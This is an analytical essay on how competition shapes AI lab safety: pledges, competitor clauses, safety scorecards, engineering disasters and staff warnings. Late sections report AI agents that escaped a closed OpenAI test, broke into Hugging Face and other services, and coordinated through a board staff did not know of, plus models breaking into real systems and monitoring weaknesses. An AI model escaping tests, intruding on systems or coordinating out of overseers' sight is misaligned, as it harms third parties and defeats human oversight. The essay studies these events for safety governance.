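The number of developers is a smaller obstacle than it seems, because governments can impose rules on the private labs in their own countries, whereas neither superpower could impose rules on the other. But private labs can lobby against such rules, as DuPont did, and a government that depends on their technology may hesitate to restrict them.

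Speed is a more serious difference. The test ban took eight years to negotiate, and the ozone treaty came 14 years after the scientific discovery that prompted it. Frontier labs release new models every few months, so a fixed limit could soon be out of date. The ozone treaty's procedure for tightening its rules would be worth copying, though AI rules would need revising much more often.

Verification is also harder for AI than for the test ban. Other countries can detect a large nuclear explosion and wouldn't mistake it for ordinary business, while a biological weapons laboratory may look like a vaccine factory. A large data centre falls in between, because it is hard to hide but outsiders can't easily tell what its computers are doing. AI developers can also test a model privately inside the data centre where they trained it, so the shortcut Fermi and Rabi proposed isn't available.

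The test ban suggests limiting what outsiders can observe, which for AI might mean capping the size of data centres or total computing power rather than how capable a model may be. But the nuclear powers moved their tests underground, and AI developers could similarly evade a cap by dispersing their training.

Losing control of AI would endanger all sides, so the problem is more like ozone depletion than the hydrogen bomb, which mainly threatened the other side. But the chance of losing control of a future AI system is much harder to measure than the damage scientists observed in the ozone layer, which makes it easier for developers to dismiss.

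### The cases nobody remembers

The pause in genetic engineering shows that competitors sometimes wait for each other, and the Soviet biological weapons programme shows that a state can sign a treaty and still break it. But we can't tell from these six cases how often either happens, or how likely either is with AI.

Writers tend to choose cases that suit their argument. *Are you really in a race?* warns about imaginary races, using the wartime atomic bomb and the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American experts wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Someone who wanted to defend racing could choose the hydrogen bomb, since the Soviet Union really was working on one. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) also discusses the missile gap, but notes that not all rushes to build new weapons have been mistaken. To estimate how often such rushes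 were mistaken, a historian would need a list of every suspected race, including the many that ended before they became famous.

Successful treaties are a biased sample too. Governments are more likely to sign agreements that ask little of them, so a good compliance record may partly reflect how easy the promises were to keep. Test ban negotiations failed for years while the proposed ban included the tests that the superpowers most wanted to hide or inspect, and succeeded once it left them out. Historians also count some cheats as compliant because nobody caught them. If defectors had not revealed the Soviet Union's biological weapons program, the country might still appear to have kept its promise not to have one.

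The historical record can't include an arms race that destroyed civilisation, because no historians would be left to write about it. The Cold War ended without a nuclear war, but that doesn't show that the risk was small.

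## What AI companies pledged and what they kept

AI companies make most of their safety promises in public, so outsiders can compare each version with the last. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing their models for dangerous abilities and protecting them from theft. Nine more companies signed later.

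In September 2023 Anthropic published a safety framework, a policy on which dangers a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI followed later that year, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, many other developers promised to publish frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that twelve developers had kept the promise and six had not.

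### The early promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with stricter protections for more capable models. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, in which Anthropic said it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind.

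Anthropic's pledge applied regardless of what other companies did, with one narrow exception. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) points out that Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", after consulting governments. Anthropic's example was a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe.

The policy affected at least one release. In May 2025 Anthropic launched its model Claude Opus 4 with the stricter level-3 protections, although it was still working out whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. But adding safeguards probably costs much less than halting training, so this case doesn't show whether Anthropic would have kept its promise to pause.

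### How the terms changed

Several companies have since added competitor clauses, which let them relax a safeguard if rivals lack it. The table draws on the excerpts that Williams and colleagues collected and, for 2026, on version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| | Old term | New term | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic, October 2024** | Pause if safeguards aren't ready, except in an extreme emergency | Might lower safeguards if a rival passes a danger threshold without equivalent ones | Its own addition to the risk would be small |
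| **Google DeepMind, February 2025** | No mention of rivals | Following its protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones | Some safeguards do little for society unless the whole industry uses them |
| **Meta, February 2025** | No earlier framework | A model is "critical" only if a catastrophe scenario couldn't happen without it | No detailed reason |
| **OpenAI, April 2025** | No mention of rivals | May relax safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous system without comparable ones | The rival's release would limit how much OpenAI's safeguards could achieve |
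| **Anthropic, February 2026** | Pause if safeguards aren't ready, subject to the 2024 clause | Promises to delay depend on what rivals are doing | A lone pause could let the least careful developers set the pace |

To use its clause, OpenAI must confirm that the rival has released such a system, judge that relaxing its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

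Meta's wording has a similar effect. If a rival has already released an equally dangerous model, Meta's model is no longer essential to causing a catastrophe, so it may fall below the threshold.

Researchers disagree about when Google DeepMind began to take rivals into account. Stelling and colleagues found no provision for this in the February 2025 version and say the company introduced one that September. But Williams and colleagues quote a sentence from the February version that makes the company's conduct depend on other organisations. They say the company removed that sentence in September but kept a narrower provision that lets it lower a model's security if similar public models have weaker security. The quotation suggests that Google DeepMind was already taking rivals into account by February.

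### What Anthropic promises now

Anthropic described version 3 as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if it paused while others kept building with weak safeguards, careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research and the world could become less safe. It wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

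Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own safety is at least as good as theirs.

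A player in an assurance game holds back if others do, so it would make promises like these. But Anthropic does not promise to delay if it is in a close race with a careless competitor. This gap is serious because Armstrong and colleagues' one-winner model predicts that developers cut safety most when the leader is only slightly ahead. Anthropic also concedes that it will often have too little information to know which situation it is in.

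The same revision added a requirement that Anthropic publish a Risk Report every three to six months explaining its decisions. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that other developers would create much of the danger anyway, both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some had concluded no lab's pledges were worth anything. Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by 26 May 2026.

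### Why small increases add up

Williams and colleagues explain that a company can safely use a competitor clause only if it has established that the rival's model is equally capable, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully raise the total risk. Companies already find it hard to measure their own models, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. They know less about their rivals, who keep some safeguards confidential, and a company in a hurry has a motive to judge the evidence in its own favour.

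Even if a company judges its rival correctly, how much another poorly guarded model adds to total risk depends on the danger. Suppose a terrorist needs help from an AI model to design a weapon, and one poorly guarded model is already available. A second may add little risk, provided the terrorist knows about the first, can easily use it and gains nothing from combining the two. Harm from bad medical advice, however, grows with the number of users. The risk of losing control also grows with each poorly controlled system, since each is another chance for a disaster. Williams and colleagues note that if one model has a 1 percent chance of causing a loss of control, a second such model could double the probability.

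An example with invented numbers shows how total risk can climb. Three labs each have a system with an independent 1 percent chance per year of escaping control. The labs take turns relaxing their safeguards, and each time, a lab lets its risk rise to half a percentage point above its riskiest rival's and regards the difference as small.

| | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C | Chance of at least one escape |
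|---|---|---|---|---|
| **At the start** | 1% | 1% | 1% | 3.0% |
| **A relaxes** | 1.5% | 1% | 1% | 3.5% |
| **B relaxes** | 1.5% | 2% | 1% | 4.4% |
| **C relaxes** | 1.5% | 2% | 2.5% | 5.9% |
| **A relaxes again** | 3% | 2% | 2.5% | 7.3% |
| **B relaxes again** | 3% | 3.5% | 2.5% | 8.7% |
| **C relaxes again** | 3% | 3.5% | 4% | 10.1% |

The total risk more than triples, although no lab ever exceeds its riskiest rival by more than half a point. Williams and colleagues call this kind of drift a "boiling frog" dynamic. They also warn that a single company could start a sudden race to the bottom.

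If every lab had to stay safer than its riskiest rival, as OpenAI requires of itself, the climb in the table couldn't happen. But the safer labs could still let their risk rise almost to the level of the riskiest. If Lab C alone took a 4 percent risk while the others stayed at 1 percent, the total risk would be 5.9 percent. If the others then relaxed to just under 4 percent, it would be about 11.5 percent. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should rule this out, but only if OpenAI estimates the total correctly.

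This remains a warning about what could happen. Williams and colleagues (October 2025) report no case of a company using its clause to lower a safeguard.

### Three attempts to keep score

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what the 16 signatories had done by the end of 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a company a point for each indicator that its own publications showed it had met. Two researchers scored every case separately, agreed on 76 percent, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

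The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, and Apple, which signed ten months after the second group of companies, came last with 13 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. They averaged 17 percent on this, and 11 companies scored zero.

A zero in this study means the researchers found no public evidence that a company kept a commitment, so the company may still have kept it. For most of the commitments, the companies never agreed to publish proof, and they have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. Some high scores are also generous. Several companies got full marks for labelling AI-made images and sound although they don't make models that produce either. The study also can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did, because they might have taken the same steps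 anyway.

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave commitments worded with "may" less credit than those worded with "will". The median score was 18 percent. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 51 percent. The median for measures against loss of control was 6 percent.

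The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence gathered up to 3 June. The experts chose how to weigh the indicators within each area, and the institute averaged their grades. No company got above a C+ overall or a D+ for its preparations against existential risk.

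| | White House commitments | Framework documents | AI Safety Index, out of 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | 80% | 34% | 2.66 |
| **OpenAI** | 83% | 33% | 2.28 |
| **Google / Google DeepMind** | 77% | 20% | 2.01 |
| **Meta** | 67% | 21% | 1.32 |
| **xAI** | Did not sign | 16% | 0.65 |

The percentages differ so much mainly because the researchers set different standards. Wang and colleagues asked whether a company had taken some visible step towards a vague promise, while Stelling and colleagues asked whether its framework was as thorough as a mature high-risk industry's would be, a standard they describe as aspirational.

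The scorers also have their own views on what companies should do. Wang and colleagues are university researchers who favour public disclosure and score companies on it. SaferAI, which works on AI risk management, based its criteria on its own earlier proposal. It also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The Future of Life Institute campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, and on one indicator it gives companies credit for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

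Despite these differences, all three rank Anthropic and OpenAI as the top two. This counts against the idea that the strongest competitors are always the least careful. But the ranking may only reflect that rich, closely watched companies publish more, and a company can rank above the others without being safe enough.

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. One of its reviewers thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

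### An outside look at Anthropic's risks

Scores based on published documents can't show whether safeguards work. To judge that, outsiders need access to a company's own evidence. In the August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that misalignment in its models, meaning aims or behaviour their makers didn't intend, posed little risk of catastrophe.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that case for METR, an organisation that evaluates dangerous AI capabilities. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples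 that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

If they are right, much of the present safety will disappear as models improve, unless the safeguards improve too.

The reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. METR had much more access to non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Whether a model has reached a threshold therefore depends on who is judging, even when the threshold looks precise.

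### The case for the companies

Anthropic's argument against pausing alone depends on who would take its place. In Gan's model, restraint by a single lab still reduced the risk, but the model assumes that all labs are equally dangerous at a given speed. A pause could do less good, or even cause harm, if the rivals were much less careful and the company that paused lost its influence over them.

The safety index only modestly supports this argument. xAI scored far below Anthropic, but OpenAI and Google, the rivals most likely to overtake Anthropic, scored much closer to it.

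A second defence is that companies wrote the early pledges before they knew what to measure. Anthropic's list of changes includes some plausible examples. In October 2024 it decided that reaching its original threshold for a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help didn't justify the stricter safeguards. It also extended the interval between full tests from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to prioritise frequency. The same revision added a threshold for models that can speed up AI research, so Anthropic was not only loosening its rules.

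But a badly chosen threshold is a reason to choose a better one, not to make a promise to pause depend on what competitors do.

Companies also disclose more than they used to. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risks from AI agents inside the companies. Anthropic has also published unflattering details about its own work. The headings in thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* include one about training directly on misaligned behaviour and another about unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

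Outside review can also lead to corrections. After examining Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) expected the company to revise the public version as the two had discussed. Such disclosure lets others find mistakes, but it doesn't oblige a company to stop when they find them.

### From pledges to laws

Governments have begun to turn some of these promises into legal duties. California's law SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that also covers models they use only internally. Stelling and colleagues report that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although it is still unclear what counts as a violation.

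Anthropic took in a million dollars in revenue about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A company can also reduce its exposure to fines by promising less, since the fines depend on what it promised in writing. The law makes pledges harder to ignore, but it may make companies more reluctant to commit to firm ones.

The European Union's AI Act goes further by placing duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to affect society as a whole. Providers can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission could now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 percent of global annual turnover (about 11 days of revenue) or €15 million, whichever is higher.

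The European rules may still allow competitor clauses. Williams and colleagues think the code lets a company compare its security with that of openly available models, but find it less clear whether the code allows such comparisons for other safeguards. Neither law limits the speed of development, nor does the White House Accord.

### Competitive pressure or learning?

A company can revise a pledge both because it learned from experience and because it is responding to rivals. Learning is often a believable explanation for changes to test schedules or to definitions of dangerous abilities. Competitive pressure better explains the changes to pause pledges, because the companies' new terms refer to rivals and Anthropic cited rivals as its reason. That pressure may have been anticipated rather than immediate, since Anthropic said the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

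A company that changes its rules because it is learning should tighten some and loosen others, so the direction of the changes is one clue to why the company made them. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each done both. Google DeepMind tightened its rules by, for example, adding coverage of manipulation and misalignment. But according to the Future of Life Institute, all four leading companies weakened their pause pledges.

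Timing can also help show why a company changed a rule, because a company under pressure has most reason to change one just before following it becomes expensive. The most suspicious example is xAI. Its draft framework set specific danger thresholds, and its model Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final version of August 2025 left the thresholds out. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the way xAI weakened its terms, whereas Anthropic explained its retreat at length. An explanation makes a change easier to judge, but a company can give a good explanation for a decision it made for commercial reasons.

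In the spring of 2026, after dropping its unconditional pledge to pause training, Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model because of the model's hacking abilities, though no pledge required it. This shows that a lab may hold back a product even when its rivals might gain. It is weaker evidence that a lab would pause training, which would threaten its whole position.

The best test of why a lab dropped a pledge may be how it responds to rules that would bind every company. If it dropped the pledge only because rivals might not follow, it should welcome a good common rule, and resistance would suggest that it prefers to race. The Future of Life Institute found that reassuring statements by leaders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI didn't match their companies' positions on legislation. This mismatch isn't conclusive, because a company can support regulation in general and have honest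 objections to a particular bill.

Outsiders could make these judgements more easily if companies published dated test results with each revision, showing how close a model was to the old threshold when the company changed it.

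## Warnings and dissent inside organisations

A published safety framework leaves many decisions to the people who apply it, such as how long to test a model, how much computing power to spend on monitoring it, and what to do when the results are unclear. Competitive pressure can influence these decisions even if nobody intends to accept more risk.

When a release date is fixed, delays in training reduce the time for testing, because testers need a nearly finished model and do most of their work late. Suppose a lab plans eight weeks of training and four weeks of testing. If training takes two weeks longer than planned, the time for testing falls by half.

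Safety work also competes with research and customers for computing power. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI expects the safeguards it announced in August 2026 to increase the computing needed for parts of its training by about 20 percent. The prospect of promotion gives people a personal reason to favour a launch over a delay, because they can point to a launch but not to an accident that a delay prevented. The ranking experiments suggest that people who are behind their peers may take more risks.

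A lab's rule for whether to launch a model when the evidence is unclear may matter most. Suppose testers think there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a serious fault, but can't prove it either way. The lab will launch the model if its rule is to go ahead unless someone proves the model dangerous, but will wait if the rule requires proof that the model is safe. Tight deadlines make this rule more important because they leave more questions unanswered.

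Executives can also see that refusing a customer's terms can lose them business. Early in 2026 the US Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's models after the company refused some terms on safety grounds. Within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's safety concerns.

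### The Challenger launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. The forecast was below freezing, and they feared that the cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints between booster sections. They wanted to wait until the O-rings were at least 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature at any earlier launch.

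The night before the space shuttle Challenger's launch, NASA's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a flight. During a break in the call, a senior Thiokol executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four Thiokol managers then approved the launch over their engineers' objections. A joint in one booster leaked, and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

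In the simplest account of the Challenger accident, managers under pressure overruled engineers who knew better. There is good evidence of the pressure. NASA flew nine shuttle missions in 1985 and aimed for 24 a year by 1990. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the presidential commission that his team had to prove the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to prove it was safe.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a different explanation, which she called the normalisation of deviance. People repeatedly see something their own standards treat as a fault, find that it did no harm, and gradually come to regard it as normal. O-ring damage first appeared on the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, although the design allowed for none. After each case, engineers at Thiokol and NASA analysed the damage, concluded that the joint still had enough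 margin, and approved the next flight. Some of the engineers who objected in January 1986 had helped make those earlier judgements.

The engineers' evidence that night also looked weak. The coldest launch had produced the worst leak, but gases had leaked past an O-ring on a warm day too. The engineers had mainly compared flights that had O-ring damage. The commission later included the undamaged flights and found a much clearer pattern. Every launch below 61°F had damaged O-rings, compared with four of the 21 warmer ones.

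The two accounts suggest different remedies. If the main problem was managers overruling engineers, giving engineers a veto would solve it. If the engineers' own standards had gradually loosened, a veto would have made little difference before the final night, because they had kept approving flights.

The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 supports Vaughan's account. NASA had reorganised its management and safety offices after Challenger, but it then got used to insulating foam hitting the shuttle during launch. A piece of foam damaged Columbia's wing, and seven more people died. Still, the simpler account explains part of what happened in 1986. NASA had formally listed the joint as a reason not to launch, and Mulloy had waived that restriction for flight after flight. Schedule pressure also helps explain why the standards gradually loosened.

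Similarly, if an AI lab's models often tried to get around restrictions during tests and little harm followed, staff might stop treating such attempts as a reason to delay.

### The 737 MAX

Competition played a more direct part in Boeing's 737 MAX. In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its existing A320 with more efficient engines. Boeing was considering a completely new plane, which would have taken years longer than putting new engines on the 737. In July 2011 American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 Airbus jets and 200 Boeing 737s. It wanted 100 of the 737s with new engines that Boeing hadn't yet committed to offering. Boeing launched the re-engined 737, the MAX, the following month.

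The new engines were larger, so Boeing had to mount them higher and further forward on the 737's low wing. In some steep manoeuvres this tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down automatically. During development, Boeing made MCAS more powerful, extended it to lower speeds and let a single sensor trigger it. In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked in an email whether the plane was vulnerable if that sensor failed.

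Competition also affected pilot training. Airlines wanted a plane that their 737 pilots could fly without expensive simulator sessions. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if regulators required simulator training, so any unfamiliar feature threatened its profits. Boeing persuaded the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to leave the flight-control software MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed didn't know how powerful the software had become.

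Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people. Between the two crashes, the FAA estimated that the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime without a fix. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix.

Boeing employees did some safety certification on the FAA's behalf. According to a 2020 report by the House transportation committee, 39 percent of respondents to a 2016 internal survey had felt undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

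In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. The Justice Department said at the time that the misconduct wasn't widespread and that senior managers hadn't facilitated it. Prosecutors charged only one of the two pilots, and a jury acquitted him.

Competition explains why Boeing updated an old design and was determined to avoid simulator training. It explains less well why the software relied on a single sensor, since the plane already carried a second one that the software could have checked. Airbus faced the same competition and did not make this mistake, although its plane also had more room for large engines.

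### Two theories of dangerous technology

Researchers disagree about whether any organisation could avoid such accidents for long. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies make serious accidents inevitable. These technologies are complex, so small faults can combine in unexpected ways, and tightly coupled, so one failure causes the next before anyone can step in. Extra safety devices may help, but they also make the system more complex.

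A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control centres and a nuclear power plant that did dangerous work with very few serious accidents. The researchers found that staff trained constantly, had backups for important tasks and could stop an operation whatever their rank. These organisations also rewarded people for admitting mistakes. In one well-known example, a sailor on the carrier Carl Vinson reported losing a tool on the flight deck. Commanders sent the aircraft in the air to land elsewhere, and the crew searched until they found the tool. The next day, the commanders publicly commended the sailor.

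The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He expected this history to favour the Berkeley group, because no weapon had ever gone off by accident, but he found many near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing a fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring made the wrong alarm sound at an airfield in Wisconsin, and pilots ran to their nuclear-armed fighters. An officer stopped them before they took off. Sagan also found that military units often hid or played down such events to avoid blame, so others couldn't learn from them.

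The theories make different predictions for an AI lab.

| | Normal accident theory | High-reliability research |
|---|---|---|
| **Serious failures** | Keep happening, in combinations nobody foresaw | Become rare if staff report faults and can stop work |
| **Using AI models to monitor other models** | Catches some faults but adds new ones, such as a blind spot both models share | Helps if people check the monitors and act on their alerts |
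| **Main remedy** | Simpler, slower and better isolated systems, and giving up the most dangerous ones | More training, more spare time and staff, and rewards for raising problems |
| **Effect of competition** | Adds to a danger that exists anyway | Uses up the spare time and staff that safety depends on |

Both theories are hard to disprove. Perrow's supporters can reply to a good record by saying that the accident hasn't happened yet, and the Berkeley group's supporters can reply to an accident by saying that the organisation wasn't truly reliable. The theories are also partly compatible. An organisation that cut its chance of disaster from 1 percent a year to 0.1 percent would have achieved a great deal, but it would still have about a 10 percent chance of a disaster within a century. Whether that is good enough depends on how bad the disaster would be.

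AI labs lack several advantages of the organisations that the Berkeley group studied. Aircraft carriers don't compete for customers, and their crews can practise the same procedures for years, while a frontier lab replaces its models every few months. Private companies can inspect one another, as American nuclear power companies have done through a joint institute since the Three Mile Island accident. But most of those companies were local monopolies that had little to lose by helping each other.

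### Warnings before the OpenAI incident

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a closed test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were looking for information to complete a task. Forlini reports that they also got into four other services. OpenAI staff took about a week to discover the break-in, the Wallstreetcn reporter 杨 wrote in *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*.

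Two OpenAI employees had warned top executives months earlier that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to a New York Times investigation of 29 September, reprinted by Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. The Times reporters saw the messages, so the exchange is well documented. The employees, who remained anonymous, said that OpenAI then added no safeguards.

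OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every safety concern seriously and has channels for reporting them (杨, 2026, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, DoNews). He also acknowledged that OpenAI needed to improve faster.

Nobody has shown that heeding the two employees would have prevented the break-in. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that the company already had tools that could detect what a model intended to do. It hadn't used them in this test because it underestimated the system. This makes the warnings look well founded, although it suggests misjudgement as well as haste.

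Each theory of accidents fits part of the incident. Forlini reports that the agents had worked together for months by leaving notes on a messaging board that OpenAI staff didn't know about. Perrow would expect such unplanned interaction. The Berkeley researchers would point to the failures to use monitoring tools and heed warnings, which better management could have fixed.

Some OpenAI staff raised security concerns with the company's leaders and board even before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022, according to *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026), a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle. Some of them thought management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. That is their interpretation of management's motives, and a fast-growing company can also neglect security because it is disorganised.

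### Three dismissals

In early October, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. OpenAI first said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). On 9 October the company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

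The three gave their own account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, describe separate circumstances for each of them:

- **Tomek Korbak** was the technical contact for METR in the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. The researchers write that he made every effort to follow OpenAI's policies as they stood at the time.
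- **Mikita Balesni** was working with other companies on a shared commitment to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. He says that he removed sensitive details before sharing material, and that he understood senior leaders to support the work.
- **Jasmine Wang** had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says that she asked the IT department to remove it, that it failed to do so, and that she reported opening a sensitive message by accident within minutes.

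They also deny leaking a story about new AI designs to the press. ABC News reported that two of them had written about their dismissals on X. Korbak wrote that he was told he had been dismissed for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni wrote that he believed OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

OpenAI hasn't published the findings of its investigation, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Labs have good reasons to control sensitive information, and critics had just spent weeks attacking OpenAI for weak security. In OpenAI's favour, the researchers also write in their letter that staff had previously been free to raise concerns and disagree openly.

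Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they could discourage staff from speaking up. The researchers write that OpenAI was still developing its rules for the investigation while they worked on it. If employees don't know what they may tell an outside evaluator, the safest choice for their careers is to say less. The letter therefore asks OpenAI to set clear rules and to keep chief executive Sam Altman's promise to give independent evaluators lasting, employee-like access.

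### Who staff can tell

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism, to create anonymous channels to boards, regulators and independent experts, to support open criticism, and not to retaliate against people who go public after other channels fail. Six signed anonymously.

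The first demand arose because OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. After the press reported this in May 2024, Altman apologised, and OpenAI released former employees from the agreements. The company responded to the letter by pointing to its anonymous hotline and agreeing that debate was important.

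California's SB 53 now makes some of these protections law. It forbids frontier developers from punishing safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, and it requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel. Private evaluators such as METR aren't among the protected recipients, so the law might not cover the kind of conversation that Korbak says he lost his job over.

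Some employees have spoken publicly after leaving. David Robinson, who says he oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's model launches, resigned in October 2026. He called the company's culture broken and argued that its reliance on trial and error "guarantees periodic failures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). 新京报's *离职员工爆料OpenAI风险意识不足* (2026) reports that he wants labs to adopt layers of protection like those in aviation and nuclear power, so that a single human error can't cause a disaster. OpenAI responded that it continues to improve its safety measures.

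Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, accused the company and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

In November, Mills (2026) reported much wider unease in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. More than two dozen sources said that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

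Two dozen people can describe a debate well, but they can't show how many of their thousands of colleagues agree with them. Worried employees are also more likely to talk to reporters. But the people closest to an unreleased model may be the only ones who can judge it, and confidentiality stops most of them from showing their evidence. The statement that lab employees signed in July 2026 at least shows that concern extends well beyond a few people who resigned.

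### Signs of correction

The labs have published more about their failures than NASA or Boeing did before their accidents. METR released a detailed report on the Hugging Face incident in late August. In September, OpenAI used a new reporting framework to disclose six more cases of worrying behaviour by its models, according to The Irish Times' *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026). The same month, Anthropic reviewed four incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during tests, and judged their behaviour misaligned.

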